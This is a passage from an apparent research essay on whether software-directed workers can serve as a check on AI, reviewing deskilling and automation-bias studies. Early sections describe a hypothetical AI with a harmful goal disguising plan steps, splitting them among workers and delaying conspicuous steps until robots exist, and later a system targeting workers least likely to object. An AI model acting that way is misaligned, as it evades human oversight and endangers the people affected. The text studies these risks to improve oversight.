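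The repetitive work that software can direct most closely is also the easiest to automate, so robots may replace warehouse pickers who take instructions through a headset well before they replace electricians. The remaining workers would tend to know more about their work and have more discretion. There would be fewer human checks, but each might be better than the average one today.

Robots also have to exist in large numbers. According to Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, manufacturers had made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots by 2025, at a cost of roughly $30,000 to $150,000 each. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that fully automated factories could at first double the number of robots in about a year. At that rate, growing from 100,000 robots to about 100 million would take ten years. It would take a little over five if the doubling time halved after every three doublings,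 as it would if robots followed the learning curve of the whole economy. Both figures are rough and count from when robots can build robots without human labour.

Human workers would have to build many of the early robots. An instruction to assemble a robot arm is lawful, and the employer wants the arm, so hardly anyone would have grounds to refuse. An AI system with a harmful goal could delay the conspicuous steps until the robots were ready to do them. Directed workers are therefore a weaker check on a plan that can wait for the robots.

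### What each side would have to show

People who count on workers to check AI would have to show that harmful plans contain steps that look wrong to the workers who carry them out, even after a capable AI has tried to disguise those steps. Researchers could test this by having an AI divide a mock plan among paid participants who don't know its purpose, then counting how often a participant raises an objection that would stop the plan. They would also have to include harmless plans to measure false alarms, and penalize refusal, as employers sometimes do, for example by docking the rest of the day's pay.

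Sceptics would have to show that overseers and monitors catch the plans that get past workers. Pointing out workers' weaknesses isn't enough, because a plan split among workers could fool overseers and monitors too. A fair comparison would give all three groups the same mock plans, including some with falsified records, and only the information each would have in practice.

Such a test should also record which harmful plans the monitor misses and which the workers miss. Suppose the monitor misses 10% and the workers miss 80%. If their misses are independent, 8% of harmful plans get past both. If the workers catch only plans that the monitor also catches, 10% get past both, the same as with the monitor alone. If the 20% that the workers catch include every plan the monitor misses, none get past both.

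## What the evidence shows about skill loss

Researchers have tested the deskilling argument by switching the software off and seeing what people can still do. They have done this with doctors, pilots and volunteers solving fractions, and have studied accountants and call-centre agents after others switched off their software.

People who do badly without the software may have lost a skill, may never have had it, or may be making less effort because they are used to help. Most of the people in these studies used the software as a tool or left it to do the job. Only the pilots sometimes took moment-by-moment instructions from it, so the evidence about pickers and other directed workers is mostly indirect.

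### Colonoscopy in Poland

The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* searched for direct evidence that doctors lose skill after using AI and found a single study, on colonoscopy. In a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the bowel and looks for polyps, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. An AI program can scan the camera's video and mark anything that looks like a polyp. The doctor still decides where to point the camera and what to remove, so the program assists with the work but doesn't direct it.

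Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared how often doctors at four Polish clinics found adenomas before and after the clinics installed an AI program in late 2021. The program switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. In the three months before it was installed, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies (226 of 795). In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of those done without AI (145 of 648), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so if the fall reflects skill, they lost skill they already had.

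The main weakness is that the clinics changed in other ways too. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the spare capacity to take more patients off the waiting list, going from 795 colonoscopies in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Busier doctors may have hurried, and Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex made little difference, but the patients may also have differed in ways nobody recorded.

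The detection rate on days with AI adds to the doubt. In randomised trials, programs like this one raised the rate by about 8 points on average. If the doctors had performed as before and the patients had been similar, the rate with AI should have been about 36%. It was 25.3%, lower than the 28.4% the same doctors had managed alone a few months earlier. The doctors may have become so much less careful that the program could not compensate. Or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, which would lower the rates both with and without AI even if the doctors had lost no skill. The drop from 28.4% to 25.3% could also be due to chance.

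Even a real fall in the detection rate may not mean that doctors lost skill. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it, and they cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less when AI was on. A doctor who looks less carefully will miss polyps that she could still recognise. The detection rate can't distinguish between these explanations because it leaves out false alarms, which are needed to calculate d′. As a rough illustration, if 40% of patients had an adenoma and the false alarm rate stayed the same, doctors would have gone from finding adenomas in 71% of those patients to 56%, and their d′ would have fallen by about 0.4.

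Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpret the change more favourably in a letter with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They call it "skill reallocation", meaning that doctors who trust the program to spot polyps may spend less attention on that and more on inspecting the whole bowel lining or deciding which growths matter. The letter has no data of its own, but it fits one of the study's findings, that doctors found as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy as before (0.063 against 0.062), although there were too few of these to prove much. In their published reply, Budzyń and two colleagues described the study as "hypothesis-generating" and asked for proper trials.

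### Later colonoscopy studies

A Norwegian trial has since tested what happens when doctors stop using AI altogether. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the use of AI. They counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. This measure requires no laboratory analysis, but the doctor estimates the size by eye.

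| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before, but this doesn't show that nothing changed. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. At the low end of that interval, their rate would have fallen from 28.3% to about 23%. The best estimate is therefore close to no loss, but the trial can't exclude a loss nearly as large as the Polish figure.

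The evidence on the newer doctors is weaker. Three of the seven did 25 colonoscopies or fewer in the last phase. The first and last phases were also about 17 months apart on average, long enough for ordinary practice to hide some loss of skill caused by AI.

Both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when their unaided work got worse, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary and fade once AI is gone. That would help an employer who wants to restore a lost skill, but it would be less helpful for human checks, which have to work while the software is in use. The experienced Norwegians also got no measurable benefit from AI, and Pedersen and colleagues think some may have disliked using it, so they may never have relied on it enough to get worse without it.

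*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a journal editorial, presents a third study as reassuring. In that study, Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at one centre for three years, covering more than 4,700 colonoscopies. Doctors who started with a detection rate of 25% or more improved even in procedures without AI, and the others did not decline. But the research team included the AI program's developers, and doctors can learn a lot in three years with or without AI. The editorial also wrongly says that the loss of skill in the Polish study was greatest among less experienced doctors, when that study included no such doctors.

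### What pilots keep and what they forget

Airline pilots have used automation for much longer than doctors have. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator, switching off different systems in turn. The pilots had flown about 18,000 hours on average, almost three-quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer, which follows a route that the pilot enters before departure.

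The 16 pilots had lost little of their manual flying skill, though only two of them ever practised flying with just the basic instruments. Flying this way on arrival at the airport, they had a total of 48 courses to follow and strayed badly from one.

The pilots did much worse at navigation. Without the computer, they had to find their way by radio beacons, a skill none of them still practised. Seven of the 16 misjudged the point at which they had to give up on landing, and six then flew the wrong heading. Only one completed the exercise without a navigation error. Nearly all could still work the radio equipment, so in the terms of the deskilling argument they could still execute a plan. They had trouble keeping track of the plan because they did not continually check the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next.

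Casner's team describe a 1971 experiment that found the same pattern. Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots could still control the aircraft, but they had lost much of their ability to recall procedures and keep track of their position.

Casner and colleagues had no earlier results for their 16 pilots and no comparison group that had flown without automation, so some of the pilots may always have been poor at navigating by beacon. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more during the session also made more navigation errors, and this accounted for about 30% of the variation in errors. Casner's team take this as a sign that pilots keep their skills if they follow what the computer is doing, but it could equally mean that inattentive people make more mistakes.

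In a larger study, *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly an approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did. This seems to contradict the finding by Casner's team about hand-flying skills, but the two studies probably measured different things. Casner's team counted only serious errors, such as straying more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude. Haslbeck and Hoermann averaged every deviation from the ideal path, so their measure would include lapses in skill that never became dangerous. Their comparison also can't separate the effect of automation from that of flying less often, since long-haul and short-haul pilots differ in both.

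Pilots may not know how much their manual flying skills have declined. In *Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010), 30 airline pilots rated their skills highly but fell below the standard for their own licence when they flew five basic manoeuvres without automation.

### Steering by commands

The flight director is a cockpit instrument that gives instructions much as a picker's headset does. It calculates how the pilot should move the controls and displays a command, which the pilot carries out by hand. The pilots in Casner's study had spent 89% of their flying hours in aircraft with a flight director. They flew about as well without it as with it, so years of following its commands had not destroyed their ability to steer.

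After breaking off a landing, a busy part of the flight, the pilots held their assigned speed better without automated help. They missed it 12 times out of 32 when they followed the flight director and let an automatic system control the thrust, and twice out of 32 when they used neither. Casner and colleagues suspect that the pilots did not fully understand how the automatic thrust system behaves with the autopilot off.

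These pilots had all learned to fly on basic instruments before they relied on commands. A picker who starts on a headset has no such earlier experience. Casner and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold if airlines cut back that early training. They also think steering by commands probably doesn't give pilots enough practice to stay good at reading the instruments.

The pilots then faced three instrument failures, with the usual warnings secretly disabled. In one, the pilot's own altimeter lagged behind the aircraft's true height. All 16 pilots said that something was wrong, and 11 compared their altimeter with the others in the cockpit. But 12, including all five who had not compared them, ignored the flight director and followed the faulty altimeter until they were more than 300 feet off. They had noticed a fault but misjudged where it was, and they overrode a correct command,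 which in a workplace would count as a false alarm.

When all the airspeed readings were wrong, 15 of the 16 pilots flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning, and eight set it off at least four times. There are no results from before automation, so nobody can say how much better the same pilots would once have done.

Drivers who follow satellite navigation, pickers with headsets and assemblers whose glasses display the next part are directed more closely than these pilots. A test of whether such workers have lost skill should measure more than whether they can find the way or build the product from memory without the device. A driver who can't recall a route may still know that a lorry won't fit under a bridge on it. The warehouse experiment proposed earlier, in which people judge sound and faulty routes, would also suit drivers.

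### An accounting firm without its software

Employers seldom let researchers study skills their staff have lost. In *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023) describe a case they found by accident while studying how automation affects accountants' work and sense of profession at a European accounting firm of nearly 1,000 people. To simplify its IT systems, the firm had just withdrawn a program it had used for seven years, and the staff had forgotten how to do the tasks it had handled.

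The program tracked clients' fixed assets, such as machines and buildings, and how much value they lost each year. In that country, the figure for the accounts often differs from the figure for the tax authority. If nobody reconciles the two, the mismatch grows over the years and becomes hard to trace. There is little official guidance, so accountants learn the job mostly by doing it. Three experienced accountants told the researchers that they were now struggling, and one felt unsure how to do the task at all. The firm's staff had to relearn it through practice.

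According to Rinta-Kahila's team, the accountants had grown complacent and paid less attention to what the program was doing, to keeping up their own competence, and to whether the program's output was right. Inattention to the output matters most for checking, because mistakes in this work can take years to surface and an accountant who has stopped examining the output has no other early warning of them. The accountants and their managers may not have noticed the loss of skill while the program was running.

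This is the clearest case of skill loss after long use, but also the least measured. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues held 25 interviews with 16 people, some from outside the firm, and did not test anyone's skill. The accountants were also unhappy about the extra work, which may have affected what they said. And the researchers would not have noticed a firm whose staff had coped well after losing their software. The program had done the task for the accountants instead of giving them instructions, so they had even less to do with it than a picker has with his route.

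### Learning with an answer at hand

Randomised experiments can show cause and effect, though so far they have mostly measured effects over minutes rather than years. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments, with 1,222 people in total. In the first, volunteers worked on 12 fraction problems, and some of them had an AI assistant. The assistant already had the solutions, so a volunteer could get one by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems to solve alone. Those who had used it solved 57% of these problems, compared with 74% for the others.

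That gap was too large because of how the researchers chose whom to count. They excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak volunteers with an assistant could pass that test by copying its answers. The first experiment dropped 43 of the 163 people without AI and only six of the 191 with it. In the second, Liu and colleagues began by testing everyone without help. The gap shrank to 71% against 77% but was still statistically significant. The third experiment found a similar effect in reading comprehension.

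Part of the gap came from people giving up. The volunteers could skip problems without penalty, and in the second experiment those who had used AI skipped 10%, compared with 7% for the others. Skipping accounts for about half of the gap in both experiments, which was six points in the second and larger in the first. Wrong answers account for the rest. The difference in skipping was statistically significant only in the first experiment. The people without AI had also just practised on 11 problems, so some of the gap reflects practice the AI users missed rather than skill they lost.

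How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal.

| Volunteers in the second experiment | Number | Problems solved alone at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Had AI and mostly asked for answers | 189 | 65% |
| Had AI and asked for hints or explanations | 82 | 76% |
| Had AI and did not use it | 37 | 89% |
| Never had AI | 277 | 77% |

The volunteers chose for themselves how to use the assistant, so these results don't establish that hints are harmless and answers are not. People who ignored the assistant (third row) had the same practice as people who never had it, yet they scored 12 points higher. Although the short test at the start had shown no significant difference between the groups, the people who ignored the assistant were probably keener or more able to begin with, and the people who asked for hints may have been too.

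Liu and colleagues cite better evidence on this point from Bastani and colleagues, who gave high-school students GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. The students later did worse without it, but a version that worked more like a tutor reduced the harm. Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied people learning a new code library. According to *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026), AI help affected how much these people learned, and the effect depended on how they worked with it. Liu and colleagues count Shen and Tamkin's study among those with small samples.

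One hopeful result about trainees comes from *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), which linked training with AI to better colonoscopies later on. But the study compared only six doctors, so a couple of talented people in one group could have produced the difference.

### What outages at a call centre can show

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's study of customer-support agents is the main evidence pointing the other way. Agents resolved 14% more issues an hour with the software, but this doesn't by itself show that they learned anything, since a novice could achieve the same increase by pasting in whatever the software suggested.

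Outages help separate the two explanations. When the software failed, the agents still worked faster than they had before they got it. If it had been doing all the work, they should have dropped back to their old speed. The gains were largest among agents who had used the software longer and followed its suggestions closely. Agents also can't choose when an outage happens, so outages affect eager and reluctant users alike, whereas Liu's volunteers chose their own groups.

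An outage is still an imperfect test. It may be too short for a lack of skill to show. Agents also get faster with experience, so the fair comparison is with similarly experienced colleagues who never had the software. And an outage tests how well agents answer customers, not whether they would spot a bad suggestion. But these agents are closer to directed workers than the doctors are, since the software proposed what to do next in each conversation, and they seem to have learned something from following it.

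### Where people lose skill and where they keep it

People may keep a skill if they form their own judgement before they see the software's answer, but the evidence is mixed. The results for the volunteers who asked for hints and the accountants who left everything to the program fit this explanation. But the call-centre agents improved even though they saw the suggestions while they were still working out what to reply, and the Polish and Norwegian doctors used similar programs in a similar way and got different results. None of these studies randomly assigned people to judge first or look first and then tested both groups without help.

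What people went on doing while the software was running fits the results somewhat better.

| Case | What people still did themselves | Without the software |
|---|---|---|
| Casner and colleagues, steering | Moved the controls, often following commands | Mostly kept the skill |
| Casner and colleagues, navigating | Entered the route and watched | Made frequent errors |
| Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, asset accounts | Very little | Had to relearn the task |
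| Liu and colleagues, asking for answers | Typed in the answer | Solved fewer problems |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, customer support | Chose a reply and saw how the customer took it | Worked faster than before they had it |
| Budzyń and colleagues, colonoscopy | Searched the whole bowel | Found fewer adenomas |
| Pedersen and colleagues, colonoscopy | Searched the whole bowel | No clear change |

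People tended to keep their skill at the parts of a task they still did and lose it at the parts the software did. The Polish doctors are the exception, but in their case busier clinics and different patients might explain the loss. Feedback probably matters too. A support agent finds out within minutes whether a reply worked, while an accountant may never learn that a figure was wrong.

This pattern spans a handful of very different studies, and other explanations are possible. For example, the call-centre novices had more room to improve than the pilots because they had more to learn. Gan and Gan point out that neither the colonoscopy nor the aviation research shows whether a change in practice causes a later change in people's ability to detect errors. They propose following the same people over time and comparing records of their work with repeated tests.

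If the pattern holds, a picker with a headset should stay good at lifting and stacking, which he does all day, and get worse at planning routes, which he never does. He also gets little useful feedback, because he never finds out whether another route would have been quicker. A veteran would probably lose only some of this skill. Taken at face value, the decline among the Polish doctors is about a third of the drop in d′ assumed in the earlier headset example, but it happened over months rather than five years. These studies are much less informative about newcomers, because the pilots and the Polish doctors had all learned their work before the software arrived, and the experiments on learners that found harm lasted only minutes or a course of lessons.

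## What the evidence shows about noticing faulty instructions

The accountants who had to relearn asset accounting lost that skill while software did the work, but nobody tested whether they would have noticed a wrong figure while the software was still running. Such a test has to give people both faulty and sound output and record how they respond to each. A few employers have produced such evidence from real work, once by accident, and researchers have produced more by studying doctors, military cadets and members of the public. The warehouse packers and case analysts described below got their tasks from software, while the others supervised it or used it as a tool.

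### Hits, false alarms and the threshold for objecting

As before, d′ is z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where a worker's hit rate is the share of faulty instructions to which she objects and her false-alarm rate is the share of sound ones. A d′ of zero means that the two rates are equal. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies these measures to people checking AI-assisted work, pairs d′ with the criterion, a measure of how much evidence someone wants before objecting:

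criterion = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A positive criterion means that she tends to let things pass. Fear of the boss should raise it.

Suppose that software issues 1,000 instructions, 20 of them faulty, and that workers object to 60% of the faulty ones and 5% of the sound ones. Their d′ is 0.25 − (−1.64), or about 1.9, which is respectable. But they make 12 justified objections and 49 false alarms, so only about a fifth of their objections are right. Now suppose the developer improves the software until only 2 instructions in 1,000 are faulty, and the workers still object to the same percentages of faulty and sound instructions.

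| | 20 faulty in 1,000 | 2 faulty in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Justified objections | 12 | 1.2 |
| False alarms | 49 | 49.9 |
| Share of objections that are justified | 20% | 2% |
| Workers' d′ | 1.9 | 1.9 |

About 49 in 50 objections will now be wrong, even though the workers' skill hasn't changed. This is because there are far fewer faulty instructions to catch and slightly more sound ones to object to by mistake. A manager who reviews the objections may wrongly conclude that the workers have become careless or stubborn.

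With 20 faults, the employer still benefits from the objections if stopping one fault matters more than avoiding about four false alarms. With 2 faults, stopping one has to matter more than avoiding about 42. That is probably true if the fault is a lethal dose, but not if it is an item put on the wrong shelf.

The workers could protect their reputation by objecting only when they are much surer. To keep a fifth of their objections justified after the improvement, with the same d′, they would have to cut their false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.1%, which would lower their hit rate from 60% to about 11%. So as the software improves, equally skilled workers either are wrong more often when they object or miss most of the remaining faults.

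This can be a sensible response. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models advice-taking in the same terms and finds that when an AI is more accurate than the person, accepting more of its advice raises accuracy, even if the person is poor at telling good advice from bad. But accuracy counts every error equally, so people who followed this rule would also accept the rare instruction that does great harm.

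People seem to shift in this direction without being told to. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people labelling images missed more targets and raised fewer false alarms when targets were rare. In one of the studies, labellers missed more than half of the targets when a tenth of the images contained one. Combining several labellers' answers made misses even more common, because most labellers were making the same mistake. An employer who changes an instruction only when most workers object could overlook faulty instructions for the same reason. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) cites older research in which operators checked an automated system less as its failures became rarer.

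### Packers who switched boxes

Some of the best evidence on workers directed by software comes from the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, whose warehouse software tells packers which items to put in which box, and in what order. In *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that packers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, which made packing slower on average.

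Sun and colleagues distinguish two reasons packers depart from the software's plan. In an information deviation, the packer has information that the software lacks and has a better solution. She might see that a padded coat won't compress as much as the plan requires. In a complexity deviation, the packer can't carry out the plan exactly, or would rather not. This can happen when an order has many items or oddly shaped ones (Miller, 2020, *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making*).

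Only an information deviation clearly involves noticing a faulty instruction. A complexity deviation looks like a false alarm because the items would have fit, but a plan that most people can't carry out quickly is arguably a bad plan.

A packer's choice of box doesn't show why she chose it. *Human-AI Interaction in Supply Chain Decision-Making* (Imdahl, 2023) reports that about three-quarters of the switches were to a larger box, and that switching raised packing time by about 50%. A packer might take a larger box because she sees that the items won't fit in the small one, or because she doesn't want to spend a minute making them fit.

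The researchers then redesigned the software to predict which orders packers were likely to move to a larger box, and to prescribe a larger box for those orders from the start. Alibaba tested the new version for two weeks in August and September 2018 by randomly assigning orders to the old or the new version. The trial covered 757 workers and 782,360 packages, according to Van Mieghem, one of the researchers. Among the orders that the new version targeted, the share that packers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. Larger boxes cost more, but Miller reports that the change could still save Alibaba more than $2.6 million a year.

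These packers deviated less because the instructions had moved closer to what they would have done anyway. A fall in deviations may reflect improved software, so it doesn't show that workers have become less able to spot faults or less free to act on them.

The new version also learned to predict what packers would do without identifying their reasons, so it would accommodate a dislike of fiddly packing as readily as real knowledge of the goods. A less benign system could use the same kind of prediction to send dubious instructions to the workers least likely to question them, though nothing suggests that Alibaba did this.

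### When an employer blocks people's corrections

Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024) measured the value of people's corrections to software by blocking some of them at random. Their study, *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, took place at Zalando, a European online fashion retailer where three of the four researchers worked. Software sets discounts there by default, and managers who specialise in a category such as men's outdoor sportswear can override it. Their changes covered about 7% of daily prices. These managers supervise the software and don't take orders from it, but overriding a price requires the same judgement as objecting to an instruction.

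The managers knew about fashion trends that were hard to put into data. But they could only lower prices, and they applied the same discount in every country, while the software could vary it by country.

In the first experiment, Zalando took the half of the managers' changes that it expected to perform worst and blocked some of them for 15 days. The managers didn't know the experiment was taking place. In the second experiment, which lasted 13 days, Zalando blocked changes of every quality across about 650,000 products in eight countries.

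| Changes blocked | Effect on profit from the products concerned |
|---|---|
| First experiment: the half expected to do worst | +237% |
| Second experiment: all changes | −13% (not statistically significant) |
| Second experiment: the half expected to do worst | +11% (not statistically significant) |
| Second experiment: the half expected to do best | −32% |

The managers' better changes were therefore worth a lot, even though their changes as a whole had no clear effect on profit. An employer who looked only at the average effect might have stopped managers from making changes and lost the good ones.

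The size of the harm from bad changes is much less certain, since blocking roughly the same kind of change raised profit by 237% in one experiment and 11% in the other. The products in the first experiment had probably been earning very little, which would make even a small gain look large as a percentage. Two weeks is also a short time for judging a discount on clothes. Blocking the changes in the first experiment cut sales by 65%, and Zalando might have had to sell the leftover stock at lower prices later.

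Huelden and colleagues suggest using software to block the overrides it predicts will do badly. This would suit a pricing department, but it is risky as a check on AI. The software relies on the company's own forecasts, so if a forecast is wrong, the software may block corrections that would have fixed the price.

Other professionals override software with less success. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who decided whether to release defendants on bail. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it would have, and most chose no better than at random, which means their d′ for the algorithm's mistakes was near zero. Judges may never have been good at predicting what a defendant will do, which is hard for anyone, so the result needn't mean that they had lost a skill.

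### Case lists in Peru

*Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports a field experiment in which software assigned work at Peru's environmental enforcement agency. In the second half of 2023, 95 legal analysts handled 1,405 cases against companies. Managers chose the cases for 39 of the analysts, and software chose them for the other 56. The software balanced workloads and accounted for legal deadlines and how long each stage should take.

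About 40% of all cases were finished by the end of the year. Analysts whose cases came from the software were 5 percentage points less likely to finish a case on time. This result is tentative because it was statistically significant only at the 10% level, and only after adjusting for differences between cases and analysts.

This is probably because managers knew their staff. Experienced analysts were 15 points more likely than others to get a given complex case when managers assigned cases, compared with 3 points when the software did. The software's disadvantage was also concentrated in complex cases, although this too was significant only at the 10% level.

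An inexperienced analyst given a difficult case could hardly have recognised the assignment as a faulty instruction. She could see that the case was hard, but not that a colleague would have handled it better, so even a very skilled checker in her position might have missed the mistake. The managers could have seen the mismatch, but the software had replaced them in that decision. The managers may also have chosen cases more carefully than usual during the experiment, because they had fewer analysts to choose for.

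The software did better when it gave advice. It suggested completion dates for randomly chosen cases, which raised on-time completion by about 4 points. The gain was mostly in cases managers had assigned.

### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced errors into decisions about child abuse, which researchers would find hard to justify doing deliberately. Hotline staff there decide whether to investigate, or "screen in", a report of abuse or neglect. From August 2016, a program gave most reports a risk score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child would be taken into care was high enough, the program labelled the report a mandatory screen-in, and staff then needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

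The county later discovered that the program had been miscalculating some of its inputs. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores for 11,802 reports and compared them with the scores staff had seen and what they had done.

Staff investigated 66% of the reports that the program had labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those it had labelled wrongly. They therefore overrode 43% of the wrong labels, even though they needed approval to do so. However, they also overrode about a third of all mandatory labels, so these figures imply a d′ of only 0.2 or a little more. This measure is somewhat unfair to staff, because they had to consider more than risk, and dismissing a correctly labelled report wasn't necessarily a mistake.

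Staff did much better when the score was too low. Of the reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest, which gives a d′ of about 0.8. They had mostly picked out families who needed help, since social workers opened a case in over half of the investigated reports with scores that were too low, compared with 15% of the others.

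The program changed the staff's decisions, so they were not simply ignoring the scores. After it arrived, the share of the highest-risk reports they investigated rose from 58% to 71%. They seem to have used the scores and still looked at other evidence.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that staff could hear the call and look up the family's records. The fault often made the program count a family's past contact with services as zero, but the records still showed the true history. A picker with a headset usually lacks this kind of information.

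The staff had also learned to screen calls before the program existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well, but they can't tell from their data. If the staff learned to notice faulty scores by screening calls without the program, the county could catch fewer of them as those staff leave.

Correcting individual cases didn't expose the fault in the program. Staff saw only a score, not the inputs behind it. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that seeing the inputs might have led staff to discover the fault, or might have made them trust the program's summary and stop opening the records.

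### Automation bias

The hotline staff largely avoided automation bias, which researchers divide into errors of commission and errors of omission. A person makes an error of commission when she acts on wrong advice despite evidence against it, and an error of omission when she overlooks a problem because the machine raised no alarm. Someone who obeys to keep her job makes neither error if she has noticed the fault.

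Experts are susceptible too. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 40 mammograms with AI suggestions, 12 of which were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly with a sound suggestion | Rated correctly with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

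The sound suggestions probably improved the figures in the middle column, so the drop overstates how much a wrong suggestion harms someone working alone. But the drop is still very large, and even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the cases that came with a wrong suggestion wrong.

Part of this may be deference to advice in general. The same paper cites another experiment in which people wrote all the advice, but some of it was labelled as coming from AI. Inaccurate advice made doctors less accurate whether or not it had that label.

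Other recent studies report much lower rates. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated what share of the cells in a sample were tumour cells, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, wrong advice made them abandon a correct judgement about whether the share was above or below 25%. Sound advice corrected a wrong judgement in 29. The 7% is not comparable with the radiologists' figures because it counts all assessments, including those where the AI was right and couldn't have misled anyone. Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's may also have protected the pathologists. Time pressure didn't make them abandon correct judgements more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

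*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public. The cadets followed incorrect AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. Training may have made the cadets less gullible, but they were still reluctant to take good advice. The experiment covered only errors of commission and did not test whether cadets would miss a problem that the AI had failed to mention.

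The choice of participants seems to matter a lot. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and earned more by hurrying. The four that found no bias all used experts on tasks that resembled their own work, and the studies that did find bias in such experts found much less of it. The radiologists are a reason not to rely too much on this pattern, since they were also experts reading the kind of image they read at work.

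Pickers are experts in their own job, like the doctors, but many are also under pressure to hurry, like the online workers. The effort needed to correct the software probably matters for them too. *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's annotations. They were less likely to correct an error when doing so took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. People who expect corrections to be tedious may also look less hard for errors.

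An AI can also change how much evidence people require. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) separates this threshold from sensitivity and argues that a recommendation shifts it because people start judging the recommendation instead of the task. When a system helps people examine possible answers without recommending one, the threshold stays about where it is without AI. An instruction might shift the threshold more than a recommendation does, since it often leaves out both the evidence and the alternatives. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply the same framework to people who look for inaccurate or unfair output. Their approach would help an employer decide whether to train its checkers or to change what happens when they speak up.

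### Whether skilled people notice more

The deskilling argument holds only if people who do a job better unaided are also better at detecting faulty instructions in it. The study of radiologists comes closest to showing this. Very experienced readers beat inexperienced ones by less than 3 points when the AI was right and by almost 26 when it was wrong. With software that was usually right, an employer who watched only ordinary results would barely have seen the difference between the two groups.

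But experience is an imperfect measure of skill. Experienced radiologists may also be more confident, or less worried about contradicting the software, and either could have raised their scores without better judgement. We can't tell from the rates of correct ratings which explanation is right. Skill at a task also doesn't guarantee skill at overriding software, as the bail judges show.

A better study would first measure each worker's unaided d′, for example by having pickers judge a set of routes with no software. The same people would then work under software that sometimes gives a faulty instruction, to test whether those with a higher unaided d′ catch more faults at the same false-alarm rate. If they don't, protecting unaided skill would do little to help people check the software. Some workers should also face a small penalty for objecting, to show how much skill still helps when objecting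 carries a penalty.

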